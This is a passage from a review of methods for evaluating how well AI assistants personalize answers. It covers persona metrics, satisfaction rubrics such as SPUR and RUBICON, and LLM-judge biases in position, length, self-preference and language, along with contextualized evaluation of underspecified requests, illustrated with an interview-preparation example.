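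C(y) = Σⱼ NLI(y, pⱼ)

where NLI is 1 if the reply implies the statement, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise.

The persona usually belongs to the chatbot, and the metric is meant to catch a bot that mentions its cats and later denies having any pets. To use it for personalized evaluation, a developer would have to supply the user's profile instead. Suppose the manager's profile has three statements: "I manage a sales team", "I have twenty years of experience" and "I have two cats". The five-line checklist implies none of them and scores 0. The 900-word walkthrough would score 3 if it opened with "As a sales manager with twenty years of experience and two cats, you know that preparation matters", even though the manager would still not finish reading it. Consistency with a profile doesn't show that the profile was relevant or that the answer used it well.

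Human ratings of PersonaChat replies, collected by Mehri and Eskenazi, also suggest that using a persona is different from replying well. One chatbot used the persona in 47% of its replies, fairly close to the 56% for the original human speakers, but its overall quality averaged 3.47 out of 5, compared with 4.36 for the humans. Persona use is still an attractive target for a metric because it is relatively easy to label. Raters' judgments of it correlated with each other at 0.81, compared with only 0.43 for whether a reply was interesting.

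A longer list of facts might not help. In *Toward Stance-based Personas for Opinionated Dialogues*, Scialom, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2020) call factual personas superficial and propose using a person's opinions instead. They trained a model to predict whether a member of the debating site Kialo would support or oppose a claim. Adding up to five of the member's earlier claims raised the model's F1 score from 40.8 to 64.8. But the score also rose from 44.5 to 57.1 for members who had no earlier claims, so some of the improvement can't have come from information about the member.

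### Personalization in task-oriented assistants

More recent work gives the profile to the user and tests whether an assistant adapts to it. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,500 user profiles and 111 tasks, such as booking a restaurant or finding a movie. The demographic details come from real people, but a language model wrote the preferences and summaries of past interactions. Another model plays the user in a conversation with the assistant. An LLM judge then receives the profile and the conversation and scores personalization from 1 to 4. An assistant gets a 2 if it uses preferences only when the user states them in the current conversation, and a 3 if it applies known preferences without the user restating them.

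Zhao and colleagues tested seven assistants, all now old, on a sample of 50 profiles. Average coherence was between 4.07 and 4.89 out of 5, but average personalization was only 1.86 to 2.32 out of 4, so coherence scores alone would have given little sign of the weak personalization. The setup partly explains the low scores, because in the main experiment the assistants saw only the conversation and could hardly apply preferences it hadn't revealed. Giving one of them, Claude 3 Sonnet, a summary of past interactions raised its personalization score on single-domain tasks from 2.13 to 2.59, while demographic details raised it only to 2.16.

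Three annotators also scored 100 of the conversations. The judge's average kappa with them was 0.78 for task completion and 0.52 for personalization, while the annotators' agreement with each other on personalization was 0.75. The annotators followed the same guidelines as the judge, so these figures measure how similarly the judge and annotators applied the rubric, not whether a user would prefer a conversation that scores 3 to one that scores 2. A model played every user, so there were no real users to ask about their preferences.

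PersonaLens takes the user into account, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant failed the user. Assistants scored lower on messaging than on books or music, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that tasks with a strict sequence of steps leave less room for preferences. A user who just wants to send a message may not mind less personalization.

### Learning from what the user writes next

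Users often reveal whether an answer helped them, for example by thanking the assistant, correcting it or rephrasing their question. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) uses these reactions in a method called SPUR. The method starts with conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. GPT-4 extracts up to three reasons for each user's satisfaction or dissatisfaction, then condenses the reasons, batch by batch, into a rubric with ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.

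For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each sign is present. If it is, GPT-4 rates its likely effect on the user's satisfaction from 1 to 10, and otherwise the sign scores 0. The total is

R = Σᵢ sᵢ − Σⱼ dⱼ

where sᵢ and dⱼ are the scores for satisfaction and dissatisfaction, so R runs from −100 to 100.

On conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, SPUR learned a rubric from about 400 labeled examples and predicted users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with an F1 of 75.4. GPT-4 without the rubric scored 68.3, and a reward model scored 52.7. Lin and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor result to its training on feedback from people who were not in the conversation. On three sets of conversations with task-oriented systems, SPUR beat GPT-4 alone by 0.7 to 9.3 points. Learning a new rubric for each set improved F1 by 9 to 21% over reusing the Copilot rubric. In the rubric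 for a booking system, for example, one sign of dissatisfaction was that users had to settle for an option they liked less.

In the interview example, suppose the applicant gets the checklist and writes, "Thanks, but what counts as an accomplishment if I've never had a job?" SPUR might give 3 points for gratitude and subtract 7 for an answer that missed the user's situation, for a total of −4. No metric in the previous sections could use this evidence about the applicant. The manager, however, may read the checklist, close the window and go to the interview. A manager who got the walkthrough and gave up after two paragraphs would also have closed the window. Without a reply in either case, a method that depends on users' reactions has little basis for telling the two outcomes apart.

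Missing reactions are a general problem. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes an evaluator for coding agents whose rubric includes patterns in the user's follow-up messages, but these exist only if the user writes again after the agent has finished. The available reactions are also uneven. In a week of Copilot data, Lin and colleagues found that users gave relatively more of their praise through thumbs and more of their criticism in writing, so an evaluator that uses only one of these sources will be biased. *CAUSE* reports a similar imbalance in benchmarks for task-oriented dialogue, where satisfied users heavily outnumber dissatisfied ones.

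The evidence also comes too late to help choose the answer, and it is only about the answer the user saw. The applicant's complaint about the checklist doesn't show that the walkthrough would have been better.

### One rubric for every user

When a conversation lacks user reactions, a metric can look for signs of progress on the task. *RUBICON* (Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) adapts SPUR to conversations in which programmers debug code with an assistant. GPT-4 generates a large pool of possible rubric items, using instructions about debugging and about what makes a conversation cooperative. An algorithm then adds items to the rubric one at a time, choosing those that best separate good conversations from bad ones in the training data. The items can describe what the assistant did, such as giving a code snippet as a solution, as well as how the user reacted.

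The researchers tested RUBICON on half of their 100 conversations. It classified 76% of them correctly, nine conversations more than a SPUR rubric learned from the same data, which scored 58%. A version of the Copilot rubric that an engineer had adapted by hand also reached 76%, although RUBICON could label more conversations with high confidence. Two of the researchers had labeled the conversations by judging whether the assistant gave concrete help with debugging. RUBICON is therefore further from the user's own verdict than SPUR, which used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

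Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they add up the items with equal weight even though their importance varies between users. SPUR lets GPT-4 vary the points with the conversation, but it uses the same list of signs for everyone. The same sign can also mean different things for different users. *BoRP* (2026) uses a five-level scale of user acceptance on which an in-depth follow-up question scores 4, because it suggests that the user has accepted the answer and wants to build on it. That may be true of the applicant, who has all evening, but if the manager has to ask again, the answer may have wasted two of the ten minutes. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) instead has a model work out what corrections, changes of subject and other reactions mean for each user by comparing them with that user's ratings.

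*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well a pooled rubric predicts individual ratings. Ninety users gave ratings from 1 to 5 to 6,474 assistant replies in their own Chinese conversations about planning tasks such as trips and gifts. A SPUR-style rubric had a Pearson correlation of only 0.13 with these ratings, and the best of the other user-blind judges reached 0.21. Simply reusing the rating that the same user had given to a similar earlier reply did better, at 0.33.

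The comparison is somewhat unfair to SPUR. Evaluators didn't see the user's next message after the reply, and they ran on an 8-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues chose GPT-4 because smaller models struggled to score the rubric items accurately. The figure for past ratings may also partly reflect how generous or strict each user is, which doesn't help choose between two answers for the same user. Reusing past ratings did worse than the SPUR-style rubric at identifying replies that left users dissatisfied, with an F1 of 0.24 against 0.30.

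## How does an LLM judge reach a verdict, and how does answer order change it?

A developer writes a prompt that ends where a score or a choice belongs, and the LLM judge reaches a verdict by predicting what comes next. This method needs no reference text or user reaction, so developers can apply it to almost any answer. But the prediction depends on everything in the prompt, including details unrelated to quality, such as which of two answers comes first.

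### From prompt to score

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical pointwise judging prompt, with a task description, the user's request, the answer, a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5, and sometimes a reference answer that would deserve full marks. The judge first writes feedback based on the rubric, then gives a whole-number score. A pairwise prompt contains two answers instead of one.

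These prompts have no field for the user, and even prompts for judging personalized text often follow this pattern. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) asks the model to be "an impartial judge" and "as objective as possible". The model scores each response from 0 to 4 based on how well it matches a reference.

The score itself is a token, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest method is to take the most probable score and ignore the rest. G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced, instead uses the whole distribution. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model first writes out the steps it would follow to evaluate a quality such as coherence. The method then computes an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

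score = Σₛ s × P(s) / Σₛ P(s)

where s runs over the allowed scores, here 1 to 5. Dividing by the sum removes any probability that the model gave to other tokens.

Suppose a judge's probabilities for the 900-word walkthrough are 0.1 for a score of 3, 0.6 for 4 and 0.3 for 5. For the checklist, they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the weighted scores are 4.2 for the walkthrough and 3.8 for the checklist. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, a developer can estimate them by running the same prompt many times with random sampling and counting how often each score appears. The personalization framework above uses 20 runs.

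With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval reached a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries, well above earlier metrics. The G-Eval paper also warns that such judges may favor text written by language models.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how much the weighted average helps. They ran four judge models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, on two sets of answer pairs for which people had marked the better answer. The average was more accurate than the most probable token in 92 of 120 comparisons. In pointwise scoring, nearly all the gain comes from breaking ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, one of the two sets. On those pairs, the average identified the preferred answer 72% of the time.

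Many prompts ask the judge to write out its reasoning before it gives a score. Wang and colleagues found that this often reduced accuracy when they used the weighted average. Scoring without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 cases. They explain that written reasoning commits the judge to one line of argument, which narrows its distribution of scores. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench, as a fraction of the scale, was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without. However, reasoning usually helped smaller models pick the better of two answers, and the loss of accuracy may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length. When a request is underspecified, the same narrowing could lead a judge to settle on one imagined reader. For example, a judge that begins by writing that interviews demand thorough preparation is already more likely to favor the walkthrough.

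The spread of a judge's probabilities doesn't show how users differ. If a judge gave the walkthrough a 2 with probability 0.5 and a 5 with probability 0.5, we couldn't tell from those probabilities which of the two job seekers would give it the 2.

A judge that repeats its scores isn't necessarily accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine people's ratings, even though those people agreed closely with each other. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, so the correlations are a poor guide to how well stronger judges would score good answers.

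### The agreement that made LLM judges popular

LLM judges became a standard method after Zheng and colleagues compared them with people in 2023, using two sources of human preferences. Fifty-eight experts compared chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions in categories such as writing, math and coding. Thousands of visitors to the Chatbot Arena website put questions to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better answer. Strong judges agreed with the human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

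That figure is now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced the judges of 2023. It also measures agreement with pooled preferences. On MT-Bench, the human verdicts came from experts recruited for the study, not from users who needed the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters had asked their own questions, but the agreement rate averages over all of them, so it doesn't show how often the judge agrees with any particular voter.

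Later studies often narrow the set of human verdicts further. When Wang and colleagues tested judges on MT-Bench, they measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs for which the human verdicts were unanimous. This gives clean labels but leaves out the 38% of pairs on which people differed, where a personal preference is most likely to matter.

### A model of position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. Two recent papers describe it with essentially the same logistic model: Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, and Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*. Let A be the walkthrough and B the checklist. The quality gap d is how strongly the judge prefers A to B when order plays no part, and the order effect b is how strongly it prefers whichever answer comes first. Then

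P(judge picks A, A shown first) = σ(d + b)

P(judge picks A, A shown second) = σ(d − b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. If b is negative, the judge favors the second answer.

A judge with d = 0.2, a slight preference for the walkthrough, and b = 0.8 picks the walkthrough with probability σ(1.0) = 0.73 when it comes first and σ(−0.6) = 0.35 when it comes second. The average over both orders is 0.54. A developer would conclude that the judge clearly preferred the walkthrough if it were always shown first, and the other answer if the walkthrough were always shown second.

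A developer can't separate d from b using a single order. This judge would produce a probability of 0.73, but so would a judge with d = 1.0 and no position bias. With both orders, the developer can convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives d + b and d − b. Half their sum is d and half their difference is b.

Researchers often summarize order effects with position consistency, the share of pairs for which a judge picks the same winner in both orders. The table shows how position consistency varies with d when b is fixed at 0.8 and the two verdicts are independent random draws.

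| Quality gap d | P(A), A first | P(A), A second | Average | Same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 88% |

Position bias therefore matters most when the judge rates the answers as close in quality. If a judge always gives its more probable verdict, order decides exactly the pairs where d is smaller in size than b.

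Answers that differ mainly in how well they fit the user tend to fall in this range. A user-blind judge has little basis for preferring either the walkthrough or the checklist, so its d may be close to zero even if the users' gaps are large. If the applicant's gap is 2 and the manager's is −2, the average is 0, and the verdict of a judge that reflected this average would depend on the order of the answers.

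*FiRE* (2026) tested LLM judges on translation and found an average consistency of only about 66% for English to Chinese, meaning that around a third of the verdicts on individual criteria changed when the two translations were swapped. The judges also agreed less with people on harder pairs, but order explained only part of this drop, because close pairs are difficult to judge even without position bias.

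### What swapping the answers can fix

The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, once in each order. Developers then combine the two verdicts in one of two ways.

The stricter method counts a win only if both verdicts agree, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does. For the judge with d = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the walkthrough wins both times in 26% of cases and the checklist in 17%. The other 57% have no winner, and developers usually treat them as ties. The order effect cancels out of the ratio between the two kinds of wins, because the odds that A wins both times rather than B are

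e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

or about 1.5 to 1 here. So the method is fair to both answers, but it leaves most close pairs undecided.

The other method averages the two probabilities, which gives 0.54 for the walkthrough. Cai and colleagues prove that under the logistic model this average is always on the same side of 0.5 as an unbiased judge's probability, but closer to 0.5. Without position bias, the judge in the example would pick the walkthrough with probability σ(0.2) = 0.55, so the difference is small here, but a strong bias can make it large. If d is 2, an unbiased judge picks A with probability 0.88. If b is 4.7, the average over both orders is only 0.53, so a clear preference looks like nearly a tie. Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem, but it requires the judge's probabilities or many repeated verdicts.

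The same effect can mislead researchers who compare judges. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that a model of a judge's verdicts that leaves out answer position can underestimate how sensitive the judge is to quality. A judge that distinguishes good answers from bad ones but strongly favors one position can appear to barely notice quality.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if raters must choose between A and B, it's impossible to tell from their choices how many saw no real difference. Suppose 60% choose A and 40% choose B. Everyone may have had a preference, or half may have had none and split in the same proportion as the rest, so that only 30% really preferred A and 20% really preferred B. Allowing a "tie" verdict separates these cases. But to distinguish a judge that finds the answers equal from one whose choice flips with the order, the developer also needs to record the verdict from each order before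 combining them.

### How much judges differ

In October 2026, *BayesJudge* estimated the order effect for three judges on pairs of news summaries. All three favored the second summary, but to very different degrees. The table converts each estimate to the b used here, which is twice the paper's coefficient, and shows the probabilities it implies for a pair with d = 0.2, excluding ties.

| Judge | Order effect b | P(A), A first | P(A), A second |
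|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is consistent with no position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for only one. On close pairs, its verdict in a single order would depend almost entirely on the order. These are small, inexpensive models, which developers often use as judges because evaluation takes many calls. The results don't show how the strongest current models behave.

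The direction of the bias can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini favored the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The newer GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance. The study is small, but GPT-4o-mini's reversal suggests that a developer can't measure a judge's order effect once and reuse the figure for a different task or prompt.

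Cai and colleagues collected a much larger set of verdicts, more than 410,000 from 21 judges, with every pair of answers judged in both orders. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and the PandaLM benchmark. The order effects again differed in size and direction.

### Position bias within a rubric

Position bias can also affect pointwise judging, even though the prompt contains only one answer. A rubric with five score descriptions is a kind of multiple-choice question, and Xu and colleagues found that judges favor certain positions in that list. They tested six open-weight judges on stories, summaries and two sets of chatbot answers. For each item, they listed the score options in ten orders, so that every score appeared in every position exactly twice. A judge without position bias would then choose each position about 20% of the time.

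On the summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the option listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

These preferences can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues had the judges score four candidate answers to each request, first with the rubric in its usual order and then averaging scores over ten different orders. The top answer changed for 15% to 41% of requests, depending on the judge and the dataset. It changed often even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had the least position bias. This may be partly because whole-number scores from a fixed order often tie, while averages over ten orders rarely do. That would be another sign that small details of the prompt have the most effect when answers are close.

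When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests, and the largest shift in a criterion's average score was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. This is a particular problem for personalized evaluation, where a developer who lists "brevity" before "completeness" may change the scores on both without having decided that either matters more.

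Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Adding worked examples of a very low and a very high score reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over different orders worked best. Averaging over three orders produced 70% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders did, while repeating one order ten times produced only 8%. But reordering reliably improved the correlation only for judges that were strongly biased to begin with. For the others, it made the scores formally fairer without bringing them closer to human ratings.

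### Correcting toward human preferences

*DIAL* (Cai et al., September 2026) treats position bias and judges' disagreement with people as separate problems. It first estimates and removes each judge's order effect, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared ranking toward human preferences. It ranks chatbots rather than individual answers, so each chatbot's score summarizes many requests.

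The first step can work even if judges don't see every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares three chatbots in a circle, with X shown before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The three quality gaps add up to zero because each chatbot's score is added once and subtracted once. The three log-odds therefore add up to 3b, and dividing by three gives the order effect, b.

*DIAL* tested its method on five judges with strong order effects, removing 95% of the comparisons in one of the two orders. Rankings that ignored order became much less accurate, while *DIAL*'s stayed stable. The second step also meant that *DIAL* needed fewer human votes. On Chatbot Arena, it ranked the chatbots well with fewer than the roughly 800 votes needed to compute a reliable ranking from human votes alone.

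The human preferences in the second step are again pooled, so a correction can work for the whole population and fail for an identifiable group within it. In one check, Cai and colleagues divided Chatbot Arena's requests into 6,910 in English and 828 in other languages, then tested whether the judges' overall ranking, once rescaled, could account for the human votes in each group. With all the available non-English votes, the test rejected the overall ranking in every trial. When they recomputed the judges' ranking from non-English requests alone, the test never rejected it. The researchers list differences between people's preferences as a topic for future work.

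### Length, self-preference and language

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM judges tend to favor longer answers. OSCAR handles this by adding a length term to the same kind of model. Suppose each doubling in length adds 0.3 to a judge's log-odds of picking the longer answer. The walkthrough is 30 times as long as the checklist, or nearly five doublings, which adds about 1.5. An otherwise undecided judge would then pick the walkthrough with probability 0.81.

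Correcting for length is harder than correcting for position. No user benefits from an answer being listed first in a judge's prompt, so b should be zero for everyone. But the applicant has good reason to prefer the longer answer, while the manager has good reason to prefer the shorter one. Removing the length term helps the manager and may hurt the applicant.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models judge each other on the Arena-Hard benchmark and compared each model's rating of itself with the average rating from the others. The differences ranged from −38% for GPT-4o, which underrated itself, to +90% for GLM-4-flash. Because the comparison is with other models' ratings, a model that overrates itself by this measure isn't necessarily wrong. To reduce the bias, the researchers pulled the judges toward their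 consensus, which raised their average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. But they acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the consensus will contain it.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges for language bias, using multiple-choice questions with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. Most judges favored the English answer, whether or not it was correct. One possible cause is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, because judges tend to favor text they find predictable. But perplexity correlated with the judges' preferences at only about −0.3 to −0.4 in the setting the researchers examined, so it explains only part of the bias. When the question was in the other language, some judges still favored English, while others switched to favoring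 the answer in that language. If a user asks in Swahili and wants a reply in Swahili, the verdict could therefore depend on which judge the developer chose.

### What remains after debiasing

Suppose a developer removes all of these biases and keeps a judge with d = 0.2 and b = 0. This judge picks the walkthrough by a small margin in either order. The manager's own gap is −0.5, so the manager prefers the checklist, and the judge's verdict is wrong for the manager. Swapping the answers cannot reveal this error because both orders give the same result.

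Debiasing can make the judge's error more consistent. With b = 0.8 and a random order, a single sampled verdict would have favored the checklist 46% of the time. Once the developer averages out the order effect and the random variation, the judge picks the walkthrough every time. It then has perfect position consistency but never agrees with this user on this pair.

Calibrating the judge with human labels shifts d toward the preferences of whoever supplied the labels. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues predicted the individual verdicts of three experts and five crowd workers after correcting for position bias. Adding the LLM judge's verdicts to those of the other raters raised accuracy for the experts from 43.7% to 65.3% and lowered it for the crowd workers from 68.9% to 42.3%. Even after the correction, the judge's verdicts on summaries were closer to the experts' than to the crowd workers'.

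## What happens when the request leaves the user's expectations unsaid?

When users don't state their expectations, even a judge with no position bias has to guess things like whether someone preparing for an interview has a whole evening or ten minutes. Researchers have tried to fix this either by giving evaluators an invented context or by having the assistant ask the user.

### Kinds of underspecified request

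Malaviya and colleagues distinguish four kinds of underspecified requests. An incomplete request lacks a fact that any answer would need, such as the league in "What is the best team in the league?" An ambiguous request has several meanings, such as "What is a transformer?", which could refer to electrical equipment or to a type of neural network. A subjective request, such as one for the greatest philosopher of the 20th century, depends on opinions or values. An open-ended request, such as one for a summary of recent work on mRNAs, is clear enough but allows many detailed answers.

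The researchers had GPT-4o classify 3,580 requests from five benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. GPT-4o labeled 76% of them open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and only 2% ambiguous. A request could have more than one label.

Open-ended requests are the easiest to misjudge because nothing seems to be missing. An evaluator who reads "best team in the league" will probably notice that the request leaves something out. The interview question looks complete, so an evaluator who prefers the walkthrough for its thoroughness may not notice that they assumed the user has time to read it.

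In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their requests. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. They then compared the first and last versions of each question that a researcher had reworded. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version had information that the first lacked. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked the scope, such as a period or place, 37% lacked the precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as its format or the criteria for a comparison.

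Wen and colleagues then removed such information from benchmark questions and scored the agents' reports against the original, complete questions. When a question had lost its scope or terminology, the reports usually covered significantly less of what the complete question asked for. But the share of cited documents that supported the report's claims didn't change significantly. An evaluator that only checked citations would therefore have passed well-sourced reports that answered a different question. Removing preferences had a smaller effect, often not a significant one. The scoring criteria came from the benchmarks, though, so the results don't show how much the preferences would have mattered to a user.

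Missing information can also make a model look less capable than it is. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, took 653 questions with images from Korean online forums and rewrote each one to state what the user had left implicit. The rewriting alone raised the scores of six models by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, a bigger gain than it got from searching the web with the original questions.

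### Giving evaluators a context

Malaviya and colleagues propose contextualized evaluation, which adds the missing information before anyone judges the answers. They used three models to classify 3,580 requests by whether they needed more context, and all three flagged 1,881. For each of these, a model wrote up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers. If someone wants help with a first pumpkin pie, for example, one question might be how much time they have for baking, with the options under an hour, one to two hours, or more. The researchers kept the questions that all three models rated as important, and GPT-4o picked one consistent set of answers.

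The result describes one possible user. For the interview question, it might specify that the user has ten minutes and has been to many interviews. Human annotators checked the contexts for 154 requests. By majority vote, they rated about 76% of the follow-up questions as important and about 90% of the sets of possible answers as realistic.

The study compared three pairs of models in three settings:

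- **No context:** the models and the evaluators received only the request.
- **Evaluators only:** the models answered the bare request, but the evaluators also received the context.
- **Models and evaluators:** the models adapted their answers to the context, and the evaluators received it too.

For each pair of models in each setting, three people judged the answers to each of 100 requests. Five model judges from outside the pair also judged the answers. The table leaves out requests where no verdict had a clear majority. For the rest, it shows the percentage where the majority preferred each model, and the remainder are ties.

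| Pair | Context given to | Human majority | Model-judge majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs. Gemini-1.5-Flash | Nobody | 40–49 | 39–53 |
| | Evaluators only | 41–51 | 54–46 |
| | Models and evaluators | 53–33 | 68–32 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet vs. Llama-3.1-405B | Nobody | 59–38 | 47–47 |
| | Evaluators only | 46–36 | 45–55 |
| | Models and evaluators | 56–24 | 75–24 |
| Gemma-2-27B vs. Jamba-1.5-Large | Nobody | 39–54 | 55–39 |
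| | Evaluators only | 37–50 | 47–53 |
| | Models and evaluators | 49–34 | 64–36 |

These are all models from 2024, so the scores are of historical interest. What still matters is how the verdicts changed between settings.

The models answered without context in both of the first two settings, so comparing these settings shows how context affects evaluators. From the first setting to the second, the model judges reversed their preference between GPT-4o and Gemini and between Gemma and Jamba, and went from a virtual tie to favoring Llama in the other pair. The human majorities favored the same model in both settings for all three pairs.

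Between the second and third settings, the answers changed but the evaluators had the same kind of information, so this comparison shows how well the models used the context. Here the human majorities did reverse, favoring GPT-4o over Gemini and Gemma over Jamba. A benchmark that never gives models a context can't detect this ability. Comparing only the first and third settings would mix the two effects.

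The human results come from small samples. Without context, Gemini led GPT-4o by 40 requests to 33, which could easily be chance. In the third setting, GPT-4o led by 48 to 30. The reversal is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o adapted well than that people initially preferred Gemini.

The model judges' instructions may explain part of their stronger reaction. With context, they were instructed to check whether each response incorporated each follow-up answer and to choose the response that incorporated more of them. Their tie rate fell from 6–8% to under 1%, as expected if they were counting matches. A response written without the context can match it by luck, for example if it covers many situations and one of them is the user's.

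### Did context make evaluators more reliable?

When only the evaluators received the context, agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points among model judges and by 3 to 5 among people. When the models being evaluated received it too, agreement was 3 to 11 points higher than without context among model judges and 3 to 9 points higher among people. All the gains for model judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six for people was.

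Agreement here means the average share of judges who chose the majority verdict, which can look high even when people are guessing. Three people who flipped coins between two answers would average 75%, because at least two always agree. If they picked at random among "first", "second" and "tie", they would average 63%. Human agreement was 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 76% with it, which is fairly close to chance. Some of this disagreement may remain however clearly the request is stated, as the next section discusses.

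Evaluators also relied less on style. The share of their written reasons for verdicts that concerned surface qualities such as clarity, tone, formatting and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Neither result shows that information about the user caused the improvement, because evaluators with context also followed a different procedure. People rated whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer before they chose between the responses, and the model judges' prompt asked for a similar check. A shared checklist might increase agreement and draw attention away from style regardless of what it contained. A fairer test would give evaluators without context a checklist of general criteria.

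Another problem is that some of the apparent shift away from style may only reflect how reasons are classified. Suppose an evaluator prefers the interview checklist because it's short. Without context, that reason counts as a surface quality. If the evaluator knows from the context that the user has ten minutes, the same reason can count as adherence to the context, which is classified as content.

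### Whom do default answers suit?

A model that gets no information about the user also has to make assumptions about them. To find out what these are, Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro rate GPT-4o's default answers from 1 to 5 for different kinds of user. The ratings suggested that the answers best suited Western users, young or middle-aged adults, people with middle or high incomes, and people with a basic understanding of the topic. On a small sample, the ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the income result is the least certain.

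Later studies measured defaults with questions whose answers depend on the country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman et al., 2026) asked 32 models questions such as "When does the tax year end?" in 12 languages without naming a place. In the 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses on average. The expected rate was 26%, because some countries share the US answer. The bias was stronger in models with instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Most responses containing the US answer were not simply wrong, since models gave it alongside a correct local answer in 17.5% of all responses and in place of one in 6.5%.

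The language of a question can also affect which country's rules a model assumes. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, put 60 questions about public rules and services to seven models in English and Chinese. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the English responses assumed US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese ones assumed China's. A Chinese student in Germany could get a fluent answer about the wrong country in either language. Without the single-answer instruction, English responses were often generic or compared several countries.

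This burdens some users more than others. *The Culture Within* (2026) observes that models treat the norms of English-speaking countries as the default, so people elsewhere have to supply context that users in those countries don't need. But when *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared metaphors that models produced with and without a named culture, the default was closer to the US version for some concepts and to another culture's for others.

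An LLM judge with the same default could easily miss the problem, so Wang and Suresh had a person classify all 2,520 responses. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) show how much the judge's assumption can matter. They had an LLM judge rate the safety of financial and health advice, first for a generic user and then for users described in profiles that professionals had written. The advice scored about 5 out of 7 for the generic user but averaged about 3 for highly vulnerable users. It averaged 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable users, so the generic user resembled somebody with few problems.

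Adding up to five facts about the user to the request improved the advice but left a gap in the ratings. The study was exploratory, and the researchers did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

### The limits of invented contexts

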